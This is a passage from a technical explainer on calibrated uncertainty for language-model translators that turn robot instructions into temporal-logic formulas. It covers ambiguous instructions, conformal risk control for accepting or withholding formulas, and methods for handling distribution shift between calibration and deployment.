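The first formula allows the robot to deliver the pass before it goes to street 4, while the second requires it to reach street 4 and deliver the pass afterwards. Every plan that satisfies the second formula also satisfies the first, but not the other way round. Sundarsingh and colleagues meant the first, so they chose it and count the second as an error.

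The guarantee therefore applies to the reading of whoever labelled the calibration set. Sundarsingh and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a user who reads ambiguous instructions differently causes a distribution shift. In an invented example, a fifth of instructions are ambiguous, and users are evenly split between two readings. The labeller always chooses the same reading, and the translator learns from its worked examples to do the same without asking. A tenth of all instructions then come from users who meant something else. If the translator matches the labeller's formula 95 percent of the time, it produces what users meant only about 86 percent of the time.

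Medical data show this kind of gap. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. The usual practice is to combine the experts' opinions into a single label and calibrate on that. Prediction sets calibrated this way for 72 percent coverage fell short by 10 percent on average when measured against the experts' actual opinions. More opinions would not necessarily help, because much of the disagreement cannot be resolved.

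Stutz and colleagues instead draw several labels for each calibration example, in proportion to how strongly the experts supported each one. For a translator, several people would write a formula for each instruction, and the calibration set would include the minority readings. The threshold would tend to fall, and the translator would ask about the "while" clause instead of choosing a reading itself. The drawback is that several people who know LTL would have to label every instruction.

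Even then, the person sees the choice only if the models produce both readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) asked ChatGPT to list every reading of five ambiguous sentences. (Signal temporal logic is a relative of LTL with time limits and continuous measurements.) ChatGPT found all the readings of three sentences, four of the five readings of another, and neither of the two readings of the last. The paper's own translator keeps every reading that the sentence's grammar permits, so it does not depend on a language model to list them.

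*SCP-NL2TL* reports that a standard benchmark for specification translators contains 114 instructions to which labellers assigned conflicting reference formulas. No translator can match both formulas for the same instruction.

### Exchangeable by construction

The delivery test drew its calibration and test tasks at random from the same 1,000 instructions. This makes the tasks exchangeable, so the theorem's guarantee had to hold, apart from human error, and the test mainly confirms that the software implements the theorem correctly. The help rates are more informative because no theorem determines them in advance.

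Many of the instructions also share a formula. English and colleagues count only 212 different formulas among the 1,000 tasks. If the tasks were spread evenly over these, more than half of the test tasks would have the same formula as some calibration task. This repetition does not violate exchangeability, but the reported help rates apply only to a narrow range of missions. A more demanding test would keep all the paraphrases of a formula on the same side of the split, as *SCP-NL2TL* does.

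A real user's instructions do not come from this dataset. She may leave out the numbers that identify each box, combine two errands in one sentence or use "while" in a way the labellers did not anticipate. To extend the guarantee to her, engineers would need to collect instructions from people like her and ask them what they meant before anyone wrote the formulas. When Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the translator on delivery tasks but tested it on other kinds of task, its success rate fell below every target.

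## Accepting or withholding a single formula

ConformalNL2LTL refers uncertain cases to a second model and then to a person. *SCP-NL2TL* is designed for use when no one is available to help the translator. It leaves the translator unchanged and adds a layer that either passes the finished formula to the planner or withholds it.

The argument for accepting or withholding a single formula is that a planner executes only one, so the user needs a limit on wrong formulas that reach the planner. Coverage of the prediction set does not provide this limit. Suppose a translator's prediction sets always contain two formulas, one of them correct, and the planner takes the likelier one, which is right 60 percent of the time. Coverage is 100 percent, but the robot carries out the wrong mission 40 percent of the time.

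*SCP-NL2TL* limits the *joint risk*, the probability that a formula is both accepted and wrong. This probability is calculated over all instructions, including those whose formulas the system withholds. If a system accepts 60 of 100 formulas and 6 of those 60 are wrong, its joint risk is 6 percent, although 10 percent of the accepted formulas are wrong.

### Conformal risk control

The threshold comes from conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a translator, the loss is 1 when the system accepts a wrong formula and 0 otherwise. More caution can only turn acceptances into refusals, so this loss never rises. *Mitigating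 LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) had already used this loss to decide when a language model should decline to answer a question.

Each formula gets a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the formula looks suspicious, and the system accepts formulas that score at or below a cut-off τ. Engineers need n calibration instructions with known correct formulas. Write R̂(τ) for the share of them whose translation is both accepted at τ and wrong. The rule picks the largest τ for which

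n/(n+1) × R̂(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side equals (accepted errors + 1)/(n+1), so the rule counts the next formula as if it were an accepted error. The following calculation uses an invented example with nine calibration formulas.

| Score | Formula | Accepted if τ is here | Wrong among them | (Errors + 1)/10 | Share of accepted that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | correct | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
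| 0.10 | correct | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.15 | correct | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 0.20 | wrong | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.30 | correct | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.35 | correct | 6 | 1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.50 | wrong | 7 | 2 | 0.3 | 29% |
| 0.60 | correct | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 33% |

With α = 0.2, the cut-off is 0.35. With α = 0.1, the rule tolerates no errors, and the cut-off drops to 0.15.

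The proof is another counting argument. With α = 0.2, the rule allows one accepted error among nine calibration formulas. Adding the new formula makes ten, and each can be set aside in turn while the other nine are used for calibration. The formula set aside can be an accepted error only if it is one of the two lowest-scoring wrong formulas, because if two wrong formulas scored lower, the cut-off would be below its score. At most two of the ten can therefore be accepted errors, so if the ten are exchangeable, the new one is an accepted error with probability at most 2/10.

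The guarantee in *SCP-NL2TL* is an average over calibration sets, like the marginal guarantee for coverage. With 200 calibration formulas and α = 0.1, the rule allows up to 19 accepted errors, and there is up to a 47 percent chance that the long-run joint risk exceeds 10 percent. An engineer who wanted 90 percent confidence that the risk stays within 10 percent could instead use the Beta calculation that Ren and colleagues use for KnowNo, which would lower the limit to 14 errors.

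### The feasibility floor

Formulas with the same score have to enter together. If L₀ of the formulas that share the lowest score are wrong, the smallest allowance that the rule can meet without withholding everything is

(L₀ + 1)/(n + 1).

In the example, L₀ is zero and the floor is 0.1. If three formulas had tied for the lowest score and two were wrong, the floor would be 0.3. A user who asked for 0.2 would then get a system that accepts nothing. Engineers can calculate the floor before deployment.

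*SCP-NL2TL* suggests lowering the floor with more calibration data, but that helps only when L₀ is small. If a quarter of all formulas are wrong and tied for the lowest score, the floor stays near 25 percent no matter how many formulas engineers collect. To lower it, they need a score that separates the tied formulas.

### Back-translation and agreement

*SCP-NL2TL* combines two scores, neither of which needs the translator's token probabilities. For the first score, GPT-5.2 translates the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 compares the result with the original instruction. GPT-5.4 gives marks out of 100 for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. This score is one minus the average mark as a fraction of 100, and a formula that breaks the grammar of the logic scores 1.

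One example is in signal temporal logic (STL), in which operators can carry time limits. According to the instruction, if proposition 1 is true then proposition 2 must be, and this "has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The translator wrote

□[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2),

which applies the rule only between 3 and 12 time units from the start. The reference formula is

□(prop_1 → □[3,12] prop_2),

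which requires proposition 2 to hold from 3 to 12 units after any moment at which proposition 1 is true. The judge gave the back-translation 95, 70, 40 and 68, for a score of 0.32, and the system withheld the formula. That counts as a success, although the instruction is loose enough that some people would prefer the translator's reading.

The second score measures disagreement among five formulas that the translator produces for the same instruction. Software groups the formulas that are logically equivalent, recognising reordered terms and a few other standard rewritings. The score is one minus the share of formulas in the largest group, so four matching formulas out of five give 0.2. The system then averages the two scores.

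Checking whether samples agree can detect uncertainty, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats across samples. In the STL test, 77.8 percent of translations were wrong when the samples disagreed, and 37.5 percent were still wrong when they agreed. Back-translation can catch some of these repeated mistakes because it tests the formula's meaning, but it did only modestly better than chance. Given one wrong and one correct formula from the group whose samples agreed, it ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Over all STL translations, the wrong formula ranked as more suspicious 66 percent of the time with agreement, 63 percent with back-translation and 71 percent with the average of the two scores.

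*Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) uses the same pair of signals for translating mathematics into formal languages. A formula can survive translation there and back unchanged and still have the wrong meaning, as *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes. In the STL test, GPT-5.2 both wrote the formulas and translated them back, so if it applied a convention wrongly in both directions, the errors could cancel out.

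### Results in three logics

The main test used GPT-5.2 with twenty worked examples in its prompt. The instructions came from a benchmark that marks the propositions in each sentence in advance, so the translator only had to get the logic right. *SCP-NL2TL* sorted the instructions into three tiers by the number of propositions in the reference formula. For each tier, it drew 200 instructions for calibration and 150 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

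They compared conformal risk control with a coverage rule that used the same score but set the cut-off at the usual conformal quantile. With an allowance of 10 percent, the results on STL were as follows.

| Propositions in the formula | Wrong if the system accepts everything | Joint risk, conformal risk control | Joint risk, coverage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 42.3% | 6.9% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 43.4% | 9.7% | 32.9% |
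| 4 or more | 55.1% | 9.4% | 37.3% |

Across the three tiers and six allowances from 5 to 30 percent, the coverage rule exceeded the allowance in 13 of 18 cases. Any excesses under conformal risk control were small enough to be chance. In one case, it stayed within the allowance by withholding every formula.

The drawback is that the system withholds many correct formulas. With the three tiers pooled and an allowance of 10 percent, it accepted 34.7 percent of STL formulas. If it used its whole allowance, then out of 100 instructions it passed about 25 correct formulas and 10 wrong ones to the planner, and withheld 28 correct ones. A perfect score would have let it accept about 63 formulas, while picking at random would have let it accept about 21.

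Agreement alone could not have met this allowance. About 160 of the 600 pooled calibration formulas were wrong even though all five samples matched, so agreement could not bring the share of formulas wrongly accepted below 27 percent. Adding back-translation separated formulas that had tied on agreement and lowered this minimum to 4.8 percent.

GPT-5.2 did worse in LTL, getting 50 to 65 percent of formulas wrong, depending on the tier. When the researchers pooled the tiers and set an allowance of 10 percent, the system withheld every formula. When they calibrated each tier separately, it withheld every formula only in the tier with the shortest formulas, which had the most errors. The joint risk in the other tiers was 7.7 and 9.8 percent. Nearly all the errors in the short formulas were wrong operators or misplaced brackets. Separate calibration is practical here because the sentences display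 their propositions, but a robot that receives an ordinary sentence would have to guess its tier.

Withholding worked much better with a more accurate translator, a smaller model fine-tuned for a logic of spatial relations called SpaTiaL. This model got 30.9 percent of formulas wrong in the hardest tier. Withholding about 23 percent of all formulas in that tier reduced the joint risk, the share of formulas both accepted and wrong, to 8.8 percent, which means almost all the withheld formulas were wrong.

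Some of the errors may come from the benchmark rather than the translator, because 114 of its instructions have conflicting reference formulas. As with ConformalNL2LTL, the guarantee is relative to how the labellers read the instructions. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) makes a similar point about translating questions into database queries, where the reported risk depends on the correctness test used to label the translations.

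### A fair reading of the coverage comparison

The coverage rule in these experiments is an adaptation that accepts or withholds a single formula. It doesn't build a set of alternatives or trigger a request for help, so its failures are not evidence that KnowNo or ConformalNL2LTL fails.

In the hardest STL tier, the rule's joint risk fell from 48.5 percent at an allowance of 5 percent to 18.3 percent at an allowance of 30 percent, even though a higher allowance permits more errors. These figures are consistent with a cut-off that accepts 95 percent of *correct* formulas at the lower allowance and 70 percent at the higher one. Such a cut-off becomes stricter as the allowance grows, and it does not limit how many wrong formulas are accepted. With the more accurate SpaTiaL translator, the same rule exceeded the allowance in only 2 of 18 cases, because there were fewer wrong formulas to accept.

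Coverage can limit joint risk if the prediction set contains real alternatives. Suppose a system executes a formula only when the set is a singleton and withholds it otherwise. By the argument behind KnowNo's guarantee, the probability that it executes a wrong formula is at most α. The objection about sets therefore applies to a planner that picks from several formulas, but not to one that acts only on singletons.

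This alternative is hard to use in practice because a set can contain the correct formula only if the translator produces it. GPT-5.2's five samples were unanimously wrong on about 27 percent of STL instructions, so a set built from them could hardly have reached 90 percent coverage. Conformal risk control avoids this problem because it only requires recognising a bad formula.

### Errors among the accepted formulas

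A user who sees the robot set off on a mission may want to know how likely it is that the mission is wrong. This probability is the joint risk divided by the acceptance rate, which for the pooled STL formulas is up to 10/34.7, or 29 percent. That is better than the 47 percent that would have come from accepting every formula, but few users who asked for a 10 percent limit would expect it to be so high.

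Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among accepted answers is more useful than joint risk, because anyone can see whether the system has answered. Joint risk is better for somebody who counts total damage, such as the manager of a fleet that receives 1,000 instructions a day and can tolerate 20 wrong missions. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats the two as separate targets for different purposes.

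The error rate among accepted formulas is harder to control because it can rise or fall as the cut-off loosens. In the worked example, it rises to 25 percent when the first wrong formula is accepted, falls to 17 percent and then rises to 29 percent. The proof of conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off becomes stricter, so it does not cover this error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which an earlier method misses its target by choosing the loosest cut-off that looks acceptable on the calibration data. The paper's method starts from a cut-off known to be safe and loosens it only slightly, but it accepts little when that starting point has a small margin.

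*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) bounds how far the simple rule can exceed its target. The bound depends on how much the cut-off moves when one calibration example changes. In a test on photographs with 1,000 calibration examples, the estimated excess was 0.6 percentage points. The excess should be small when the score ranks errors well, but the STL scores rank them only moderately well.

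If a translator is often wrong, the system must withhold many of its formulas, even when the score perfectly separates correct formulas from wrong ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share to withhold as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the translator's error rate and α is the highest error rate the user allows among accepted formulas. For GPT-5.2 on STL, with μ = 0.47 and α = 0.1, the system would have to withhold at least 41 percent of formulas.

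### Executing several readings at once

A planner can sometimes satisfy two readings of an instruction without knowing which one the user meant. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) samples several formulas, ranks their distinct meanings by frequency and joins the top k with "and". The system synthesizes a controller for the combined formula, or withholds the mission if it can't. Conformal risk control chooses k to limit the joint probability that the system issues a controller and that the controller violates what the user meant.

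The formula no longer has to match the user's meaning exactly; it can also be stricter. For the delivery instruction with the ambiguous "while", the robot can satisfy both readings by reaching street 4 before it delivers the pass. Other pairs of readings conflict, such as two that send the robot to different rooms and require it to stay there. The combined formula is then impossible to satisfy, so the system has to withhold it.

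### Withholding compared with asking

*Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) measured how much asking the user improves on a confidence cut-off alone. The system translates requests to a digital assistant into short programs. Using 100 low-confidence translations, the study compared running only the programs above a cut-off with asking people whether an English paraphrase of each program matched the request. In another variant, the system translated the approved paraphrase again and ran the resulting program instead.

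| Rule | Programs run | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| Run those above the cut-off | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Run those whose paraphrase people approve | 68 | 31 | 37 |
| Translate the approved paraphrase afresh and run that | 68 | 40 | 28 |

When asked, people approved nearly all the correct programs but also 37 of the 67 wrong ones. Some paraphrases did not show the difference between two programs. In a second study, people chose from a list of paraphrases instead, and their choices corrected five programs but made four correct ones wrong. The participants were judging other people's requests.

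*SCP-NL2TL* already produces an English version of every formula, so it could show this version to the user whenever it withholds a formula. The joint-risk guarantee would not cover formulas the user then approved, so engineers would have to calibrate the system and its users together. In the pooled STL test, about 37 of every 100 formulas were wrong and withheld. If users approved 55 percent of these, as in the study, the joint risk would rise from 10 to about 30 percent.

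Asking suits a robot whose user is nearby, knows what she meant and can understand the options. It lets the robot complete the mission, whereas withholding the formula leaves her to rephrase the instruction or do the job herself. Withholding suits a translator that runs unattended or that engineers can't modify, if doing nothing is safe and the translator is usually right. A warehouse robot that skips an unclear order overnight loses a few hours, but a rescue robot that stays put may do more harm than one that guesses. A system can also do both. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) calibrates one threshold for whether to respond and another for how many options to offer, so a robot could refuse the instructions it is least certain about and ask about the rest.

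## What happens when deployment differs from calibration

In an experiment, shuffling the scenarios makes the calibration and test sets exchangeable, but a company that sells robots can't shuffle its customers' homes into the calibration set. The failure rate a customer sees therefore depends on how much her home, orders and way of speaking differ from those in the calibration set.

### What breaks exchangeability

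Several changes can make the calibration scenarios unrepresentative:

- The robot meets new rooms and tasks. A planner calibrated on counters with three objects may have to work in a cluttered kitchen or water the plants.
- A different user means something else by the same words, as with the delivery instruction whose "while" had two readings.
- Engineers replace the language model, reword the prompt or change the number of samples.
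- Users adapt to the robot. Someone who finds it reliable may start giving it harder jobs, while someone tired of its questions may learn to say which drawer she means.

Even a small technical change, such as drawing fewer samples, can make a prediction set miss the correct answer more often. Suppose a translator has a threshold of 0.25 and a 40 percent chance of producing the correct piece of a formula in each sample. With ten samples, the piece must appear in at least three to enter the prediction set, which happens 83 percent of the time. If engineers draw only five samples to save money, the piece must appear in at least two, which happens 66 percent of the time.

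Feliren and colleagues warn that the robot's requests for help can also cause a shift in their navigation test. Some shifts do no harm. For example, the planner in *CoFineLLM* stayed above its coverage target in a new environment.

### Easy commands, hard commands and the average

A change in the mix of commands can lower coverage, even if each command is as easy or hard as before. Suppose a threshold covers the correct option for 98 percent of easy commands and 68 percent of hard ones. If nine commands in ten are easy, average coverage is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 68 = 95 percent, which meets a 95 percent target. With equal numbers of easy and hard commands, the same threshold gives 83 percent coverage.

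| Share of hard commands | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 89% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 100% | 68% |

Low coverage on hard commands is a problem even without a shift. In the original mix, hard commands are a tenth of the total but account for 64 percent of the misses. If the company calibrates on a fair sample of all its customers' commands, the guarantee holds for those commands as a whole, but a customer who gives only hard commands gets 68 percent coverage.

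Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each group of commands separately. Each group then has its own threshold and its own guarantee, which holds even if the mix of groups changes in deployment. The robot asks for help more often with hard commands and can ask less often with easy ones.

Calibrating each group separately requires enough scenarios in each group. If 400 calibration scenarios have the original mix, only 40 are hard. With a 95 percent target, the threshold for hard commands is the 39th smallest of those 40 scores, and there is an 8 percent chance that long-run coverage on hard commands is below 90 percent. The robot must also identify which group a new command belongs to, and it may not recognise that an instruction is ambiguous.

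### How far coverage can fall

The size of the shift limits the loss of coverage. The usual measure of the shift is *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose engineers have calibrated the robot and fixed its threshold. For each possible scenario, the prediction set then either contains the correct option or misses it. The scenarios in which it contains the correct option form an event, A. Write P(A) for its probability under the calibration distribution and Q(A) for its probability in deployment. By the definition of total variation distance, d,

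Q(A) ≥ P(A) − d(P, Q).

Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

The first inequality holds for any fixed threshold, so the same subtraction applies to Ren and colleagues' stronger guarantee, which is for the specific calibration set they drew.

In the example with easy and hard commands, moving from a 90/10 mix to a 50/50 mix is a shift of 0.4, so the bound allows coverage to fall from 95 to 55 percent. Coverage actually falls to 83 percent, because the loss is 0.4 times the 30-point difference in coverage between the two groups, or 12 points. It would fall by 40 points only if the sets always contained the correct option for easy commands and never contained it for hard ones.

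The bound can be useless when it uses the distance between distributions of whole scenarios. If every scene description in a new house differs from every description in the calibration set, that distance is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. But coverage depends only on the nonconformity score of the correct option, so the bound can use the distance between the two distributions of scores instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the fact that this distance is never larger than the distance between scenarios. If the planner performs as well in the new house as in the old ones, the scores may hardly change.

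Measuring that distance requires scores from correctly labelled scenarios in the new house, and an engineer with enough of them could recalibrate instead. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding the possible effects of a shift than for certifying a particular robot.

### Giving some calibration scenarios more weight

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound for calibration scenarios that differ in how closely they resemble deployment. Engineers give each calibration scenario a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for those they trust more. The new scenario gets a weight of 1 and an infinite score. The calibrated quantile is the smallest score for which the scores at or below it hold at least a share 1 − α of the total weight.

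Write w̃ᵢ for a scenario's share of the total weight, w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_N + 1). Let Z be the sequence of all calibration scenarios followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new scenario and the i-th one swapped. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ).

If the scenarios are independent, each d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the i-th scenario and the new one. The factor of two arises because swapping these scenarios changes two places in the sequence.

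Suppose that three of the nine calibration scores in the earlier worked example, 0.41, 0.70 and 0.93, come from the customer's home, and the other six come from a laboratory whose distribution differs from the home's by 0.2. With equal weights and α = 0.2, the quantile is 0.70 and the bound allows a coverage loss of 2 × 0.2 × 6/10, or 24 percentage points. Lowering the weight of each laboratory scenario to 0.25 reduces the allowed loss to 11 points but raises the quantile to 0.93. The confidence threshold then drops from 0.30 to 0.07, so the robot asks more questions.

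Weights help only if some calibration scenarios resemble deployment more than others. If all nine came from the laboratory, lowering their weights would shift weight to the infinite score until every option entered the set. Engineers must also choose the weights without looking at the data. They can use a simple rule, such as giving recent scenarios more weight, without knowing exactly how the distribution is changing. If the distribution hasn't changed, the original guarantee still holds.

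For a gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weighting calibration examples so that the weights shrink by a constant factor with age. They tested a factor of 0.99 on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, with a coverage target of 90 percent. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2 percent of outcomes, while the weighted version covered 89.0 percent with intervals about 7 percent wider. When they shuffled the data to remove the drift, ordinary conformal prediction covered 89.9 percent.

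The same weights handle a sudden change, such as a new language model, once enough new scenarios have arrived. After k new scenarios, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, or about 5 percentage points after 300. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the weighted approach from coverage to other losses, which could include the joint risk of accepting a wrong formula.

### A translator calibrated on deliveries and tested on other tasks

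Sundarsingh and colleagues measured the effect of a severe shift on ConformalNL2LTL. They calibrated the translator on delivery tasks, as before, and tested it on 200 new instructions about communication (such as "Send sensor data as soon as you get confirmation from agent 4"), interaction with people (such as greeting a user and answering a question), and exploration (such as going to a region and exploring further if the map is still uncertain). They told the language models which skills the robot had and how to write the new propositions, but kept the threshold from the delivery tasks.

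| Target | Correct formulas, deliveries | Correct formulas, new tasks | Formulas needing a person, deliveries | Formulas needing a person, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 79.5% | 0% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 80.5% | 2.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 84.5% | 4% | 6% |

At the 99 percent target, the translator failed on 15.5 percent of instructions, although the user had allowed only 1 percent. The new tasks had the same proportions of easy, medium and hard formulas as the deliveries, so longer formulas do not explain the drop. Sundarsingh and colleagues consider the results reasonable for such a large shift, but the user would have had no warning that the translator was missing its target.

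The failure rate rose by 15 to 16 percentage points at each target, but the share of formulas for which the translator asked a person for help rose by no more than 3.5 points.

A fixed threshold allows this because the translator never compares its samples with the correct answer after calibration. It asks for help only when several options reach the threshold. If an unfamiliar task splits the model's samples between two operators, both may enter the set and trigger a question. If the model instead writes the same wrong operator in all ten samples, the set contains only that operator and the translator accepts it. Calibration on deliveries showed that such confident mistakes were rare for deliveries, but not how often they occur when the robot has to relay a message.

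Most errors occurred because the correct piece was missing from one or both models' sets. Lowering the threshold cannot add a piece that neither model ever samples, which may be why raising the target from 95 to 99 percent recovered only five points. The published figures again count halts together with wrong formulas, so some failures may also be translations that halted because the two models' sets had nothing in common.

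A fleet manager can't rely on the help rate to detect a shift, because the rate may stay the same or fall if the planner becomes confidently wrong.

### Weights for a known change in the inputs

In Barber and colleagues' method, the weights reflect a general judgement about which scenarios to trust. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, calculates weights from the inputs instead. The weight of a calibration scenario is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of its input in deployment divided by the probability of that input in calibration.

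If hard commands rise from 10 percent of the total to 50 percent, each hard calibration scenario gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each easy one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so one hard scenario counts as much as nine easy ones. The threshold falls until average coverage under the new mix returns to 95 percent, perhaps with 99 percent on easy commands and 91 percent on hard ones. The method still does not guarantee coverage for each group.

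Unequal weights make the calibration data less informative. By a standard formula, 400 scenarios with these weights are equivalent to about 144 equally weighted ones. Types of input that are rare in calibration cause a bigger problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers a region of inputs that is 21 times as common in the test data as in calibration, while the ratio elsewhere is about 1. A guarantee that depended on the largest ratio would be about as weak as if there were only 19 calibration scenarios instead of 400. The paper develops tighter guarantees, including some for ratios that engineers have to estimate.

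A large likelihood ratio can at least make the robot ask for help. As in the method of Barber and colleagues, the new scenario's weight is assigned to an infinite score, but here that weight is the scenario's likelihood ratio instead of 1. Suppose 100 calibration scenarios have a total weight of 100 and the new one has a weight of 21. The infinite score then holds 17 percent of the combined weight. Because this exceeds α = 0.15, every option enters the prediction set and the robot asks for help.

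This method requires the correct answer for a given input to stay the same, so it fails when a new user means something else by the same words. If "put it away" meant the cupboard to the labeller but means the dishwasher to the new user, and each input is as common as before, all the ratios are 1 and the threshold does not change.

*KMM-CP* (2026) explains that the method also requires every deployment input to be one that could have occurred in calibration. A delivery dataset contains no instructions to relay a message, so no weighting of deliveries can represent that task. Even when both conditions hold, engineers need to know the ratio or estimate it very accurately, which is difficult for free-form instructions and scene descriptions. Feliren and colleagues mention such weights as a possible correction for new buildings but report their results without them.

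### Allowing for a shift of limited size

Engineers who don't know how deployment will differ from calibration may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the difference. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) construct prediction sets that keep their coverage for every test distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. They measure distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation.

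By the earlier bound, a total variation shift of size r can lower coverage by at most r, so the method calibrates for 1 − α + r to keep coverage at least 1 − α after the shift. A user who allows 15 percent failures and expects a shift of up to 0.05 needs a threshold calibrated for 90 percent coverage. With 400 scenarios, this threshold comes from the 361st smallest score instead of the 341st.

Unlike likelihood-ratio weights, robust sets also protect against a change in what users mean, as long as the total shift stays within the limit. This protection makes the sets larger, because the threshold has to guard against the worst shift within that limit. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that Cauchois and colleagues treat a change in the inputs the same way as a change in the answers for given inputs. The paper separates the two and obtains more efficient sets.

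Robust sets are of little use when the shift is larger than the allowed failure rate. In the test of ConformalNL2LTL, success fell to 79.5 percent against a 95 percent target, which implies that the score distributions differed by about 0.15 or more in total variation. A method that corrects for this shift would have to calibrate for 110 percent coverage, which is impossible, so it would include every option. Other f-divergences use different formulas, but none can add a piece that is missing from the models' samples.

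Engineers also have to choose the largest shift the guarantee should cover. Cauchois and colleagues provide ways to estimate this limit from available data, but future shifts may be larger than past ones. The guarantee no longer applies if the actual shift exceeds the limit, and setting the limit too high makes the robot ask needless questions.

Roboticists have used robust methods mainly for movement and monitoring. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses them to predict whether a running system will violate a temporal-logic requirement. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies them to robot planning in changed environments and also considers the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows small changes to every score and large changes to a few. Neither paper studies a robot that takes instructions in language. Sundarsingh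 and colleagues leave a robust version of ConformalNL2LTL to future work.

### Adjusting the failure allowance during use

Another approach makes no assumption about the shift and corrects the robot as errors appear. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed allowance with one that changes after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

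Here αₜ is the allowance used for order t, and errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the correct option and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how quickly the allowance changes. With α = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.0425, which tends to enlarge the next set. A set that contains the correct option raises it by 0.0075. The increases and decreases cancel out when 15 percent of sets miss.

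The proof adds up the updates. After T orders, the allowance has moved by γ times the difference between αT and the number of misses. It can't move far, because below 0 the set contains every option and can't miss, and above 1 the set is empty and must miss. Each of these pushes the allowance back. The share of misses therefore differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting allowance. This holds even if every order comes from a different distribution.

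However, the guarantee takes effect slowly. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, and α and α₁ both 0.15, the bound after 1,000 orders is still 17 percentage points. Bringing it down to 5 points takes 3,420 orders, or almost a year at ten orders a day. With γ = 0.05, it takes 360 orders, but the allowance fluctuates more, so the robot may ask needless questions for a while and then act too freely. The guarantee also covers only the overall share of misses, so a robot could meet it with a long run of correct actions followed by a run of failures.

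Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, tune the step size over time, so users do not need to know how fast conditions are changing. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing online methods as still slow to adapt and proposes a faster one.

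For a robot that asks for help, the bigger obstacle is learning errₜ. In their first experiments, Gibbs and Candès predicted how much share prices would fluctuate, and they could observe the true value after every prediction. When a robot asks for help, it learns whether its set contained the correct option, because the person either picks an option or rejects them all. When it acts on a singleton without asking, it learns of a mistake only if somebody notices and reports it, and a shift makes these mistakes more common.

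Treating silence as success makes the robot ask for help too rarely. Suppose its sets miss on 15 percent of orders, as intended, but nobody reports two thirds of the misses. The software records a miss rate of only 5 percent, so it raises the allowance. With γ = 0.005, the allowance rises from 0.15 to about 0.20 over 100 orders, and the robot asks less and makes more unreported mistakes. If people still report a third of the misses, the allowance stops rising only when the true miss rate reaches 45 percent, because the recorded rate then matches the 15 percent target.

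The robot could ask the person to check a random tenth of the actions it would otherwise take without asking, and count each miss found this way ten times. This would correct the average update, but it would add questions and make the threshold less stable. The person must also be able to recognise the right answer. Someone who doesn't read LTL can't confirm a formula and may learn that it was wrong only after the robot has finished the mission.

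### Screening out unusual instructions

A system can instead refuse to apply its guarantee to instructions unlike those in its calibration set. *SCP-NL2TL* does this before it translates anything. Software converts each instruction into a vector and measures its average distance to the nearest instructions in a reference set. It then compares this distance with those of m ordinary instructions kept aside for the purpose. The instruction receives the value

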